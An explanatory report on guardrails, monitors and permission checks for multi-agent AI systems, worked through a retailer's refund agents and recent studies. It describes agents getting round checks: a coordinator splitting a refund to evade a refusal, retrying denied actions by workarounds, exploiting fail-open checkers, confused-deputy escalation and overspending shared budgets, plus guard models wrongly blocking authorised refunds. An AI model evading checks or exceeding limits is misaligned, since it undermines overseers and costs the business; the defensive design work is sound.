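Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models on AgentDyn, the benchmark whose tasks make agents change their plans. At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded against any of the models. Qwen3.6-flash completed 66.7% of the tasks with or without ActGov, while DeepSeek-v4-pro dropped from 76.7% to 60.0%. With Progent, the same two models completed 15.0% and 21.7%. However, Zhang and colleagues had developed ActGov's rules on half of AgentDyn's attack cases, with human review. When they used rules developed on AgentDojo instead, no attack succeeded, but DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10.0% of the AgentDyn tasks. A retailer that added several new tools could expect a similar drop in completed tasks until it revised the rules.

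*Think Before You Act* measured how much each part of a combined check contributes. Its system, JevAct, uses code to check facts in the database and a decision model to answer questions about the conversation. A decision model returns probabilities for fixed answers without writing text. In one run of 50 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 50% without checks, 57% with the decision model alone, 68% with the code alone and 72% with both. Adding the decision model to the code gained only two tasks, so most of the benefit came from the code.

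On 260 labelled calls, the decision model wrongly flagged only 2 of the 159 good ones but caught only 32 of the 101 bad ones. In 42 of the bad calls, the agent had misunderstood what the customer wanted, and no question covered the error because the questions came from the airline's policy. A refund on the wrong order could likewise pass if it obeyed every written rule.

Models also cost more to run. *Think Before You Act* reports a cost of about $0.0017 per airline task for its decision model and $0.0231 for GPT-4.1 answering the same questions. If refund requests cost the same, the retailer would pay $1.70 or $23 a day for its 1,000 requests. Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuide uses a large model to review the conversation at every customer turn and costs about $0.40 per conversation, or $400 a day. Fixed rules cost almost nothing to run, but writing and testing them costs money.

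### Why trials of these checks disagree

Four trials from 2026 tested checks on tau2-bench's 50 airline tasks and reached different results:

| Trial | What decides | What happens to a rejected call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Code that reads the database | It does not run, and the agent gets a reason | Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% |
| Kang and colleagues | GPT-5.4 with a map of the procedure | The software removes it, but a repeat in the same customer turn can pass | Tasks solved in all four runs rose from 46% to 62% |
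| *Think Before You Act* | Code and a decision model | The agent revises it up to twice, then its next proposal passes unchecked | Tasks solved in all three runs rose for four agents and fell for two |
| Im | GPT-4.1 mini reading a shortened conversation | In the strictest setting, it does not run if two corrections fail | No significant change in forbidden writes |

The checker in Im's trial lacked information that the others had. It received only the latest 20 messages, cut to 800 characters each, or only 8 messages if the text was still too long. In one retail conversation, the order's status began at character 950 of a tool result, so the checker never received it. The checker rejected a legitimate change five times because the status was unconfirmed, and the software ended the task. In another conversation, the cut removed the step in which the customer had proved their identity. Im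 traced the fault in these two conversations but did not measure how much of the overall result it explains or repeat the trial with a corrected checker. By contrast, Reddy and colleagues used code that read the complete database record.

The trials also differed in how much there was to prevent. The airline tools in tau2-bench carry out a cancellation even if the policy forbids it. Reddy and colleagues tested an agent running on GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, and found that 78% of its failures left the database wrong without producing an error message. In the 26 tasks where a rule blocked at least one call, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24, the change was small enough to be chance. One rule, on which bookings a customer may cancel, produced nearly all of the gain. It blocked 161 calls, all correctly. A second trial with three times as many runs gave almost the same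 improvement.

In tau2-bench's retail tasks, the tools already block many forbidden changes, so additional rules can prevent few more. When Reddy and colleagues added rules, the success rate on these tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The difference could be due to chance, and they attributed it largely to a bug in their rules. In Im's trial, agents without checks made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline conversations but only 0.8% of retail ones. The retailer should find out which actions its payment service already blocks before writing rules to block them.

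Im found "no significant effect", which does not show that the checks are useless. The trial's 2,160 conversations were split across two sets of tasks, two models and four settings. In the mildest setting, the software recorded failed checks but let the changes go ahead, so it could not have prevented any. The main comparison was between no checks and the strictest setting. For GPT-4.1 mini on airline tasks, 11 pairs of runs had a forbidden change only without checks, and 4 had one only with them. This difference favours the checks, but chance could explain it. For GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, the checks spoiled 17 outcomes and rescued 4, a difference that was also not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

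Some of the gains in the other trials may come from giving the agent a second attempt. *Think Before You Act* tested this with a placebo that sent every proposed change back once, whether or not anything was wrong with it. For GPT-4.1, the placebo made little difference, while the real check raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 26% to 40%. For gpt-oss-120b, the placebo and the real check each raised that share from 32% to 42%. A fair test of a guardrail therefore needs a comparison group that gets the same number of retries.

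PolicyGuide's largest gain was on telecom tasks, where the share solved in all four runs rose from 19% to 61%. A rival system that checked only changes to data reached 20%. This fits the proof by Kang and colleagues, because telecom support consists largely of guiding customers through settings on their own phones, and a skipped step may never involve a change that the agent makes. PolicyGuide's verifier works out the next step of the procedure before the agent answers each customer message, and tells the agent what it is. Putting the same map of the procedure into the agent's prompt helped much less. On a smaller set of telecom tasks, it raised the share from 25% to 32.5%, compared with 67.5% for the separate verifier.

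JevAct also did well on telecom tasks, where all eight agents improved. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent without checks, solved 82.5% of tasks in all three runs, up from 74.6%. But the improvement disappeared when gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead of GPT-4.1. Results with simulated customers may therefore not carry over to real ones, so the retailer would have to test a check on its own past requests.

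### When the checker fails or runs out of time

A checker can crash, lose its connection to the database or take too long. The system fails open if the action then goes ahead, and fails closed if the action stays blocked. In the 1975 paper that set out least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that systems refuse access unless something explicitly permits it, which favours failing closed.

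Several of the systems tested on tau2-bench fail open, meaning that they let a call proceed when the check itself fails. Reddy and colleagues chose this for their rules because they did not want faulty code to cause additional wrongful blocks. JevAct treats a crash in its checking code as "no violation found", and PolicyGuide lets the agent continue if its verifier fails. Failing open keeps an experiment running, but it is dangerous where money is involved. Suppose the retailer's checking code expects an amount such as `60.00` and crashes on `60,00`, which the payment service accepts. Anyone who could get an agent to write the amount with a comma could then bypass the check.

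Aegis is stricter about input it can't fully read. It searches arguments nested up to 32 levels deep and flags anything deeper as suspicious. In one of its tests, attackers hid text 50 levels down, and Aegis flagged the call without finding the text.

The refund system receives about 42 requests an hour if they arrive evenly. If the checker is down for an hour and fails closed, up to 42 customers wait longer for their money. If it fails open and the payment service still enforces the limits of €200 and one refund per order, 42 single-order requests could cost up to €8,400. Without those limits in the payment service, the loss could be much larger. Refunds should therefore fail closed, and the most important limits should not depend on the checker alone.

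The choice is less clear for order lookups. `get_order` returns only the customer's own orders even when the checker is down, so the retailer could allow these calls during an outage. The agents could then prepare requests, and only the refunds would have to wait. A general tool such as `search_orders` should fail closed.

Aegis pauses the agent and waits up to five minutes for a person's decision, so the retailer also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers in time. If a request for a €240 refund goes unanswered, the retailer should keep the refund blocked and leave it in the queue for staff. Approving unanswered requests automatically would let the most refunds through without review when staff were busiest.

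The system also needs to tell the agent whether a check rejected its proposal or failed to run. An agent that receives only "refused" may look for a way around the refusal, as the coordinator did when it split the coffee machine refund, or it may repeat itself. In one airline task, the agent that Reddy and colleagues tested kept running into the same block and failed all five attempts. A message such as "check unavailable, request saved for later" gives the agent a reason to stop, and the software can enforce this by refusing further attempts on that order until the checker is back.

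A lost reply can cause a duplicate refund. If the checker approves the kettle refund and the payment goes through, but the confirmation never reaches the agent, the agent may try again. The software should give each refund a unique number before sending it and reuse that number for every retry, so that the payment service can recognise the repeat and pay the €60 only once.

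## Checking what several agents do together

Software can check each agent's actions correctly and still miss a violation that several actions produce together, if no check covers all of them. In the refund system, this could happen when one agent reads data and another sends it out, when authority grows as agents pass on a task, or when two agents share a spending limit.

### Violations that no single agent commits

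In the leak of neighbours' addresses through the broad `search_orders` tool, one agent would have read the data and another would have sent it out, without either exceeding its permissions.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) addresses such cases with a list of forbidden combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. All tool calls pass through one gateway, which records the types of action already taken in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. In 544 data-theft cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, the gateway blocked every theft. When Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the list, 39.9% of the thefts succeeded. The gateway also starts each session with an empty history, so an attacker could read data in one session and send it in another.

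Such a list is too coarse for the refund system, where almost every request involves reading an order and then writing to a customer. To distinguish a proper reply from a leak, the check must take into account which data went into the reply.

An agent with few permissions can gain authority by passing work to an agent with more. For example, the retailer might add an advice agent to answer product questions from visitors who have not logged in. It can forward messages to the coordinator but has no authority over refunds. If a visitor asks it for €150 back on a toaster, it forwards the request. The coordinator treats the message as an ordinary task, and a payments agent pays because €150 is below its limit. The advice agent has in effect issued a refund. Security researchers would call the payments agent here a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has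 none.

The shared limit can fail because of timing, even if both payments agents use the same running total. Late in the day, the system has paid out €24,900 of its €25,000, and each payments agent proposes an €80 refund at the same moment. Both checks read the same total and make the same calculation:

24,900 + 80 = 24,980 ≤ 25,000.

Both refunds pass their checks and go out, bringing the total to €25,060. If each payments agent makes one refund at a time, two agents can overspend by up to €200 and n agents by up to (n − 1) × €200, which is €9,800 for 50 agents.

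In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) proves that independent checks cannot protect any shared budget, because two actions can each be within budget from the same starting point but exceed it together. Heng gave teams of a planner, an executor and a verifier a joint budget of 20 command runs. The teams exceeded it in all five trials, and in four out of five when they could see the live count. When the surrounding software kept the count and refused the 21st run, no team exceeded the budget. Five trials per setting is a small sample, but the last result did not depend on luck, because the software made a 21st run impossible.

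### Reserving money before paying it

To prevent the overspend, the software has to check the budget and claim the money in one indivisible step. Let B be the daily limit, P the amount already paid and R the amount reserved for refunds in progress. The software admits a refund r only if

P + R + r ≤ B,

and it adds r to R before any other check can read the figures. For the first €80 refund, the sum is 24,900 + 0 + 80 = 24,980, so the software reserves the money. For the other refund, the sum is now 24,900 + 80 + 80 = 25,060, so that refund has to wait.

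When the payment service confirms the first refund, the software moves €80 from R to P. If the payment has definitely failed, the software releases the reservation. Sometimes the outcome is unclear, for example because the connection broke. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents, which in such cases charges the reserved maximum if it has no better measurement. The retailer would likewise count the €80 as spent until it could establish that the money never left.

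Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested reservations with three agents that called a paid language model simultaneously under a joint budget of 60 units. Each call cost 23 units, but the software had to estimate the cost in advance and allowed 31. When the agents checked the budget before the call and recorded the cost afterwards, all three made their calls and spent 69 units in total in each of 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation, no trial exceeded the budget, but only one agent could make its call, even though two calls would have cost 46 units. The trials were nearly identical, so they show the mechanism but not how often it causes trouble in practice. Refunds avoid the problem of cautious estimates because the amount is known in advance.

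The lock causes little waiting, because the software needs to hold it only while updating the figures and can release it before the bank processes the payment. The second customer may wait much longer. If the first refund fails, the second can go ahead, but if it succeeds, only €20 remains and the second customer has to wait for the next day's budget.

Long reservations cause avoidable waits. If the retailer reserved money for 40 refunds of €240 each while they awaited staff approval, it would tie up €9,600, or 38% of the daily limit. The retailer should therefore reserve the money only after an employee approves the refund, even though the day's budget may have run out by then.

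The retailer could instead give each payments agent a fixed quota of €12,500, so neither needs to check a shared account. This is less flexible. If each agent has paid out €12,450, each has €50 left and neither can make an €80 refund, although €100 remains in total.

| Method | One agent's €80 refund | The other agent's €80 refund | Day's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of the same total | Paid | Paid | €25,060 |
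| Reservation in a shared account | Paid | Waits | €24,980 |
| Fixed quota for each agent | Waits | Waits | €24,900 |

*Concordat* (2026), another system for running agents, splits the budget whenever one agent hands work to another, subtracting the new agent's allowance from the first agent's so the two can't spend the same money twice. An error in the splitting code can defeat this protection, as in an early version that accepted negative allowances and so let an agent increase its own budget by handing over work.

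### Which events could have influenced which

Reservations protect a total, but they do not reveal whether a reply contains another customer's data. For that, the software needs to know which events could have influenced the reply, and a list sorted by time does not contain this information. Consider three entries from such a list:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:01 | An employee approves a €240 refund for Ada |
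| 10:00:02 | The coordinator receives a complaint from Ben |
| 10:00:03 | A payments agent proposes a €240 refund for Ben |

A rule that large refunds need an earlier approval would let Ben's refund through, because an approval comes earlier in the list. A rule against refunds that follow a suspicious message could wrongly block Ada's refund because of Ben's complaint. Order numbers would separate the two cases, but an agent's summary or a forwarded note may not include one.

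Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, instead use a relation that Leslie Lamport introduced for networks of computers in 1978. They write u ≺ v if event u happened before event v and may have influenced it. This holds in three basic situations:

- The same agent, tool or person produced u and later v.
- Whoever produced v had already received the message u.
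- u is a tool call and v is its result, or u is a result that someone used before producing v.

The relation also extends along chains, so u ≺ v and v ≺ w imply u ≺ w. Two events are concurrent if neither comes before the other under this relation. Mathematicians call such a relation a partial order because it leaves some pairs unordered. If separate agents handle Ada's and Ben's requests, Ada's approval and Ben's refund are concurrent, regardless of their clock times. If one coordinator handles both requests in the same conversation, the relation orders the two events, because anything the coordinator has read might influence what it does next.

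Palumbo and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that must scan its code for security flaws before publishing it. A scan counts only for edits that came before it in the partial order, so the agent can't scan first, add faulty code and then publish. In their demonstration, the agent wrote a database query that an attacker could exploit. The monitor blocked publication until the agent had run the scan, repaired the query and passed a second scan.

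### How FORGE applies rules to an event graph

FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, stores the partial order as an event graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, and an arrow leads from it to each later event that used it. FORGE builds the graph by wrapping the functions through which agents call models, run tools and make web requests, so the agents' own reasoning loop stays the same.

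When an agent proposes an action, FORGE holds it and finds the message that led to it. It waits until its rule engine has received every event in the graph that the action depends on. It adds facts about the action and the verified identity behind it, then applies the policy. A denial overrides a permission, and the operator sets a default for actions that no rule covers. If FORGE blocks an action, it returns a reason so the agent can try something else.

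The policy is written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. In slightly simplified notation, the retailer could prevent the address leak like this:

```text
OthersData(e) :- SearchResult(e).
OthersData(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), OthersData(d).
Deny(a)       :- ReplyToCustomer(a), OthersData(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first rule attaches the label `OthersData` to every result of the broad order search. The second rule is recursive, because it attaches the label to any event that depends on an already labelled event. The third rule blocks any labelled reply to a customer.

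Suppose the search returns 50 orders, the records agent summarises them, and the coordinator drafts a reply from the summary. The label spreads from the search result to the summary and then to the reply, so FORGE blocks the reply. It would do so even if the coordinator reworded every address or there were more agents between the search and the reply, because the rules track connections rather than wording. The rules always produce a verdict, since a finite set of events can produce only finitely many labels.

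This also makes the rule too strict. FORGE treats everything a model writes as dependent on the whole conversation it received, so a harmless "your parcel arrives tomorrow" from the same coordinator would also carry the label. Finer rules can apply to individual arguments. For example, FORGE can allow an email if the recipient's address came from the user's request, even if the agent has also read an untrusted document.

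Another option is to have the agent remove the sensitive part. Palumbo and colleagues gave one person separate agents for private life, work with a manager, a project team and a client. When the manager's agent asked about the person's availability, the private agent's first answer mentioned doctor's appointments and stress. A rule that used a language model to look for such reasons blocked the answer. For the second attempt, the private agent's model received only the rejected answer and the objection, and returned a list of free and busy times. Unlike the purely structural rules, this kind of check can miss a cleverly worded detail.

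### What the guarantee depends on

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no action denied by the policy will take place, on two conditions. One is complete mediation, which means that FORGE must intercept every relevant action before it takes effect. This corresponds to Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor always be invoked. If a payments agent could open a direct network connection that bypasses the wrapped functions, the guarantee would not cover actions taken through that connection.

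The other condition is faithful observation, meaning that the events, connections and identities in the graph must match what happened. A missing arrow can hide a leak, while an extra one only makes the rules stricter. If the records agent saved addresses in a shared file and FORGE did not record that the coordinator read it, the label would not pass from the file to the coordinator. A similar gap can occur when a tool starts several tasks at once and their messages reach other agents before FORGE has recorded them.

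The guarantee also does not cover whether the policy is right. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate an airline's written policy into Datalog five times and tested the results on three tasks. Two translations did as well as the handwritten rules, succeeding in all 15 trials, but the worst succeeded in only 10. The main fault was a rule that required an acceptable reason for every cancellation, although the airline requires one only for cancellations based on insurance. The recorded conversations used to test the translation contained no cancellation that should have been allowed, so the test could not reveal the mistake.

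FORGE does not replace reservations either. It waits for the events an action depends on, but two simultaneous €80 refunds don't depend on each other. A Datalog rule can add up the day's refunds, but nothing in this procedure makes the check on one refund wait until the other has been paid.

### What FORGE achieved in tests

The table shows the main results. The times are averages per run.

| Test | Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE | Time |
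|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-safety system | Unauthorised accesses in 15 trials | 40 | 0 | 59.4 to 67.3 s |
| AgentDojo | Successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% | 5.93 to 7.70 s |
| AgentDojo | Harmless tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% | As above |
| tau2-bench, airline | Tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% | 67.1 to 70.7 s |
| tau2-bench, retail | Tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% | 63.8 to 63.6 s |

The drug-safety system is the closest to the refund system. Its five agents look for links between medicines and health problems in a US government database. An agent may query the database only if the user has the right role and a supervisor function has approved that agent session. FORGE blocked 40 unapproved queries. The agents then obtained approval and reached the correct answer in all 15 trials, as they had without FORGE. However, the error message told them to keep requesting approval until they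 got it, so the test measured whether agents follow a procedure. It did not include a supervisor that might refuse permanently.

On AgentDojo, both groups of agents also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results. FORGE's finer rules lowered the task completion rate by 21 percentage points, which is a large loss for an office assistant. An earlier system, FIDES, has a stricter policy that blocks important actions once the agent has read anything untrusted. With that policy, agents completed far fewer harmless tasks, only 33.2%, while 0.6% of attacks succeeded. The benchmark counts some blocked attacks as successful. Excluding those, FORGE's attack success rate falls from 0.9% to 0.2%. In the remaining cases, the agent recommended an attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE did not check.

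The customer-service gains came from tasks in which FORGE blocked an action. In airline tasks with at least one blocked action, the success rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. In the other airline tasks, it stayed at 84.8%. The gain varied across the models the agents ran on, which were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 improved by 14.5 points on airline tasks, while Gemini lost 1.5.

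The median check took less than a millisecond in these customer-service tests. Most of the delay in the drug-safety system came from blocked agents having to request approval and try again.

### Passing on permissions

The visitor's €150 refund would have failed if the payments agent's authority had depended on who requested the work. A sub-agent should hold, for each task, at most what both it and the agent or person instructing it may do. Muruaga expresses this as a rule for each step in the delegation chain:

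S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ).

Here S(pᵢ₋₁) is the authority of whoever passes on the task, and S_role(pᵢ) is what the receiving agent's role permits. The symbol ⊓ keeps only the resources, types of action and classes of data that both sides allow. Forbidden combinations from either side still apply, so passing on a task can add to them but not remove any.

For the kettle, the coordinator passes on authority to refund up to €60 on order 48213. The payments agent's role permits refunds of up to €200 on any order in the current request, so the overlap is €60 on that order. The advice agent has no authority over refunds, so there is no overlap. Muruaga's system does not check every argument of a call, so the retailer would need a separate rule to enforce the €60 limit.

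If the payments agents could use only the tools they share with the coordinator, they would have nothing to do, because the coordinator has no refund tool. The system therefore has to store what an agent may do itself separately from what it may ask others to do. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) similarly distinguish the tools an agent can call from the effects it has authority to produce.

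Muruaga proves that, under this rule, the resources an agent can reach never increase from one step of the chain to the next. All 99 test scenarios, with chains of two to eight steps, gave the expected result. But the proof covers one chain at a time, and the rule alone does not stop two payments agents from each inheriting the same unspent €100, so the retailer still needs a shared account or separate quotas. On AgentDojo, the full system reduced the share of users' tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved risky actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused them.

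A service that receives a request from another service needs proof of the sender's authority. Many agents act as the user, for example by operating a website in the user's name, and the website can't tell the agent from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens that name both. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed credential that identifies the agent, the person it acts for and the permissions it has received. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let people log in to services and give apps limited access to data such as their calendar.

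In the refund system, such a token could authorize one payments agent to refund up to €60 on order 48213 until 10:15, on behalf of the manager responsible. The payment service would verify the signature, which would be invalid if anyone had raised the limit, and would refuse a request for €61.

A valid token proves that someone granted authority, but not that the refund is justified. An agent misled by a planted instruction can present a valid token. A token also contains no running total, so two tokens for €80 each could together exceed the daily limit. *Provable Authority* (2026) addresses this limit problem by reserving the amount against both the individual and the total limit before issuing a single-use credential.

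Tokens can also remain valid after the action they authorise is no longer needed. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent may keep working after the agent that instructed it has changed its plan. If a customer withdraws the kettle complaint, the payments agent may still hold a valid token for the refund. The retailer's 15-minute expiry limits this risk. Revoking a token immediately would require the payment service to check before each refund whether the token has been revoked. Revocation is harder when coordinators share a sub-agent, because ending one coordinator's authority should not end another's. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that keeps access open as long as one independent chain of authority remains.

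The payment service may also not be able to verify how the agent got its authority. *AI Identity* (2026) reported in April that no widely deployed token format carried an explicit delegation chain that a recipient could verify cryptographically.

### One central checker or one for each agent

A central checker has the information needed to enforce joint limits and forbidden combinations, but it must handle related decisions in sequence. Muruaga's guarantee against forbidden combinations holds only if the gateway admits actions one at a time. Otherwise, two agents could each carry out half of a forbidden pair at the same time, just as two payments agents can both spend the last €100.

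Speed is unlikely to be a problem for the retailer. In a test that replayed recorded requests against a fixed event graph, FORGE made about 24,000 decisions a second, so checking the retailer's 10,000 daily actions would take less than half a second in total. Outages and attacks are greater risks. If the central checker fails closed, it blocks all actions and every agent has to stop. Anyone who takes control of the checker can approve any action. The checker also gathers information about every customer request in one place.

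Separate checkers avoid a single point of failure, and each needs access only to its own agent's data. They work well for limits on a single call, such as the €200 cap. They can't enforce a joint limit unless they share an account or have fixed quotas.

Agents that compare information in pairs can still miss a conflict. In Heng's example, one check requires agents A and B to have the same value, another requires B and C to have the same value, and a third requires A and C to have different values. Any two of these requirements can hold together, but all three can't. Pairwise checks are sufficient when the connections between agents form no loops, as when every agent exchanges information only with a central hub. The hub should be ordinary software that holds the shared data, not a coordinator agent, which would also have incomplete information. Heng's teams overspent even though they had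 a planner and a verifier.

The retailer can combine the two approaches. Each payments agent's checker can enforce the €200 cap, while the payment service's database holds the daily total, the reservations and the list of refunded orders. Heng found that established tools of this kind did as well as the more general system when they already had the relevant information. The retailer would need an event graph only if agents had access to data that must not reach every customer.

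### When agents belong to different organisations

A central checker is harder to arrange when the agents belong to different companies. The courier that delivered the kettle might have its own claims agent. If the customer claims €60 from the retailer and another €60 from the courier for the same cracked lid, both may pay without exceeding their own limits, because neither has a record of the other's payment. To prevent this, the companies could keep a joint register of claims and reserve each claim before paying it. They could also agree that the courier pays for all transport damage and the retailer for everything else, which works like a fixed quota.

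The retailer's event graph also ends at the company's boundary, so it can include a message from the courier's agent but not the documents or instructions that influenced that message. The retailer should therefore treat the message as untrusted input, even if a signature proves who sent it. The signature still helps against impostors. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settling a claim, where a malicious agent could pose as the hospital and submit false bills.

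Permissions don't automatically carry over either. Zhou and Zhang note that the right to read a document doesn't necessarily include the right to send it to an outside service for processing. If the records agent sent photographs of damaged goods to another company for analysis, the retailer would have to check that transfer separately. Its software could not control what the recipient did with the pictures.

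Official work on this problem is at an early stage. The project Booth and colleagues proposed in February 2026 would focus on agents within an enterprise and leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work.

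## Deciding who may veto an action and what happens next

Several checks may apply to the same refund and disagree about it. A guard model might reject a €150 refund that breaks no written rule, or an employee might want to approve one that a rule forbids. The retailer has to decide in advance who can veto which actions and whose decision is final.

### Who can hold a veto

A fixed rule can veto any action that can be ruled out without judgement, such as a second refund on one order. Other cases can go to a guard model, a second language model that reviews proposed actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains why OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a separate reviewer. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete tasks, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide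 whether an action should run.

In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent may work freely. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

A guard model is only useful if the agent can't persuade it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that sees the user's messages and the coding agent's tool calls, but none of the agent's explanations. The drawback is that the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

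Another agent in the system can also hold a veto. The coordinator has the customer's complaint, so it could notice that a payments agent is about to refund the wrong item. But it shouldn't be the only check, because its job is to settle requests and it was the agent that split the coffee machine refund. Anthropic's system also reviews hand-offs between agents. A sub-agent receives its task where a user's request would normally appear, so a reviewer looking only at the sub-agent would treat any task as authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the task when the coordinating agent passes it on, and can deny it then. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results return, but at that stage it only adds a warning.

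An employee can phone the customer or make an exception that nobody wrote down, but has limited time and attention. An outside party, such as the customer's card company, may know things the retailer doesn't, for example that the card is stolen. In the refund system, the vetoes could look like this:

| Veto-holder | What it could stop | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the payment service | A second refund on one order, or payouts above €25,000 a day | Nobody case by case; a manager can change the rule |
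| Rule in the checking software | A refund above €200 | An employee |
| Guard model | A refund that the photographs don't support | An employee, for that refund only |
| Coordinator | A refund for the wrong item | An employee |
| Employee on duty | Any proposal that reaches the queue | A manager |
| Card company | A refund to a blocked card | Nobody at the retailer |

### Any veto, a ranking or a vote

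The simplest way to settle conflicts is to let any veto prevail. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write such policies in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Their software allows a call only if at least one permission covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and every part of the check runs without error. A broad permission can't cancel a prohibition, and adding a prohibition never makes the system more lenient.

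Wrongful vetoes add up when any one checker can veto an action. Suppose three checkers err independently, and each catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 1.2% of harmless ones, the rate Yuan and colleagues measured for Aegis. If any one of them can veto, they catch 99.9% of harmful actions but wrongly stop 3.6% of harmless ones, or about 355 a day. If a veto needs two of the three votes, they catch 97.2% and wrongly stop 0.04%, or about 4 a day.

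On these figures, a vote beats a single checker on both counts, but they assume that the checkers' errors are independent. Three guard models built on similar language models will probably make many of the same mistakes. A vote also makes no sense between checkers that have different information. If the payment service has already paid out €25,000, two models without access to the running total shouldn't be able to outvote it. Voting is reasonable when several models assess the same question from the same evidence, such as whether a photograph shows a cracked lid.

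Most practical systems use a ranking. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual order, in which prohibitions come first, then rules that automatically approve low-risk actions, and a person decides whatever is left. This saves staff time, but one careless approval rule can let almost everything through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands. For 5% of users, the rule covered every command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as approving every Python program. Auto mode, in which a guard model reviews actions in place of the user, ignores such broad rules.

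A ranking also has to cover which vetoes a person can reverse. In Codex, a user can approve a denied action, but the reviewer examines it again and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. The retailer could likewise let staff release a €240 refund, but not a second refund on the same order.

### What the agent learns from a veto

After a veto, the agent should receive an explanation of what was wrong. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that named the violated rule and gave a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". With the hint, agents repeated blocked calls less often and recovered 48 blocked actions instead of 34. Task success rose overall from 68.9% to 70.9%, close to the 72.7% achieved without a guardrail. Success rose for four of the five models but fell for the largest, from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each task ran only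 once per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Software can sometimes repair a denied call. If an agent proposes spending 70 units when only 40 remain, a program can search for a nearby call that the policy allows and suggest 40. Sankar and colleagues tried this on 252 recorded denials caused by wrong argument values and found a permitted alternative for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds.

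Explaining a veto does not help if the rules leave the agent no way forward. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks, found this fault in 4 of 53 draft rules for a retail agent. One rule blocked every tool until the customer had proved their identity, including the tools for looking up that identity. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a guard model blocked a refund three times even though the company had approved it in advance and the customer had confirmed it. The guard required proof of a completed claim review. The agent reread the order, failed again and handed the customer to a person. One version of this guard never approved the authorised action in 8.1% of harmless conversations.

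The reason given for a veto can also reveal too much. In a simulated negotiation in *Organizational Control Layer* (2026), the software gives a seller agent the reason its draft offer was rejected but withholds the buyer's price limit. The retailer should also be careful about revealing its fraud rules to the coordinator, which might repeat them to the customer.

### Limiting retries

Without a limit on retries, an agent can keep trying variations of a denied action until one passes. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex tells the agent after a denial not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. The limit on total denials is necessary because an agent that alternates forbidden and harmless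 actions never reaches three in a row. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) proposes a design in which the software permanently blocks the call once the retries run out and sends a person the whole history.

The retailer should count attempts per order, not per agent. Otherwise, when one payments agent fails to make a refund, the coordinator could pass it to the other agent, whose count would start from zero.

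An approval may not cover a retry either. In an airline test in *NOMOS*, a customer confirmed a booking, the call failed because of a formatting error and the agent tried again without telling the customer. The software blocked the second attempt because the confirmation covered only one. This limit matters because an agent may change something between attempts. The retailer could allow an identical retry under the same refund number and ask for approval again if the order or amount has changed.

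### Half-finished work and waiting agents

A veto can leave a task half done. Suppose the coordinator has told the customer that the €60 for the kettle is on its way, and the card company then refuses the payment. The software can release the reserved money, but the customer still expects the €60.

*Cordon* (2026) avoids this by treating the whole task as one transaction. The software makes reversible changes immediately but holds back effects on the outside world. When the steps are complete, it checks them together, then either releases the held effects or discards them and undoes the reversible changes. The kettle message would have waited for the payment check. But the card company answers only after the payment request has gone out, so the safest order is to send the request, wait for confirmation and then write to the customer.

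When an action has already had an effect outside the system, the system needs a compensating action, which makes up for the earlier one without erasing it. For the kettle, this would be a second message with an apology and a request for other payment details. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes how an earlier system, SagaLLM, stores a compensating action for every step and runs them in reverse order if something fails. It criticises SagaLLM for relying on a language model to choose the compensating action and its inputs, since the model can get either wrong. The retailer has only two tools with outside effects, so a developer can write both compensating actions in advance.

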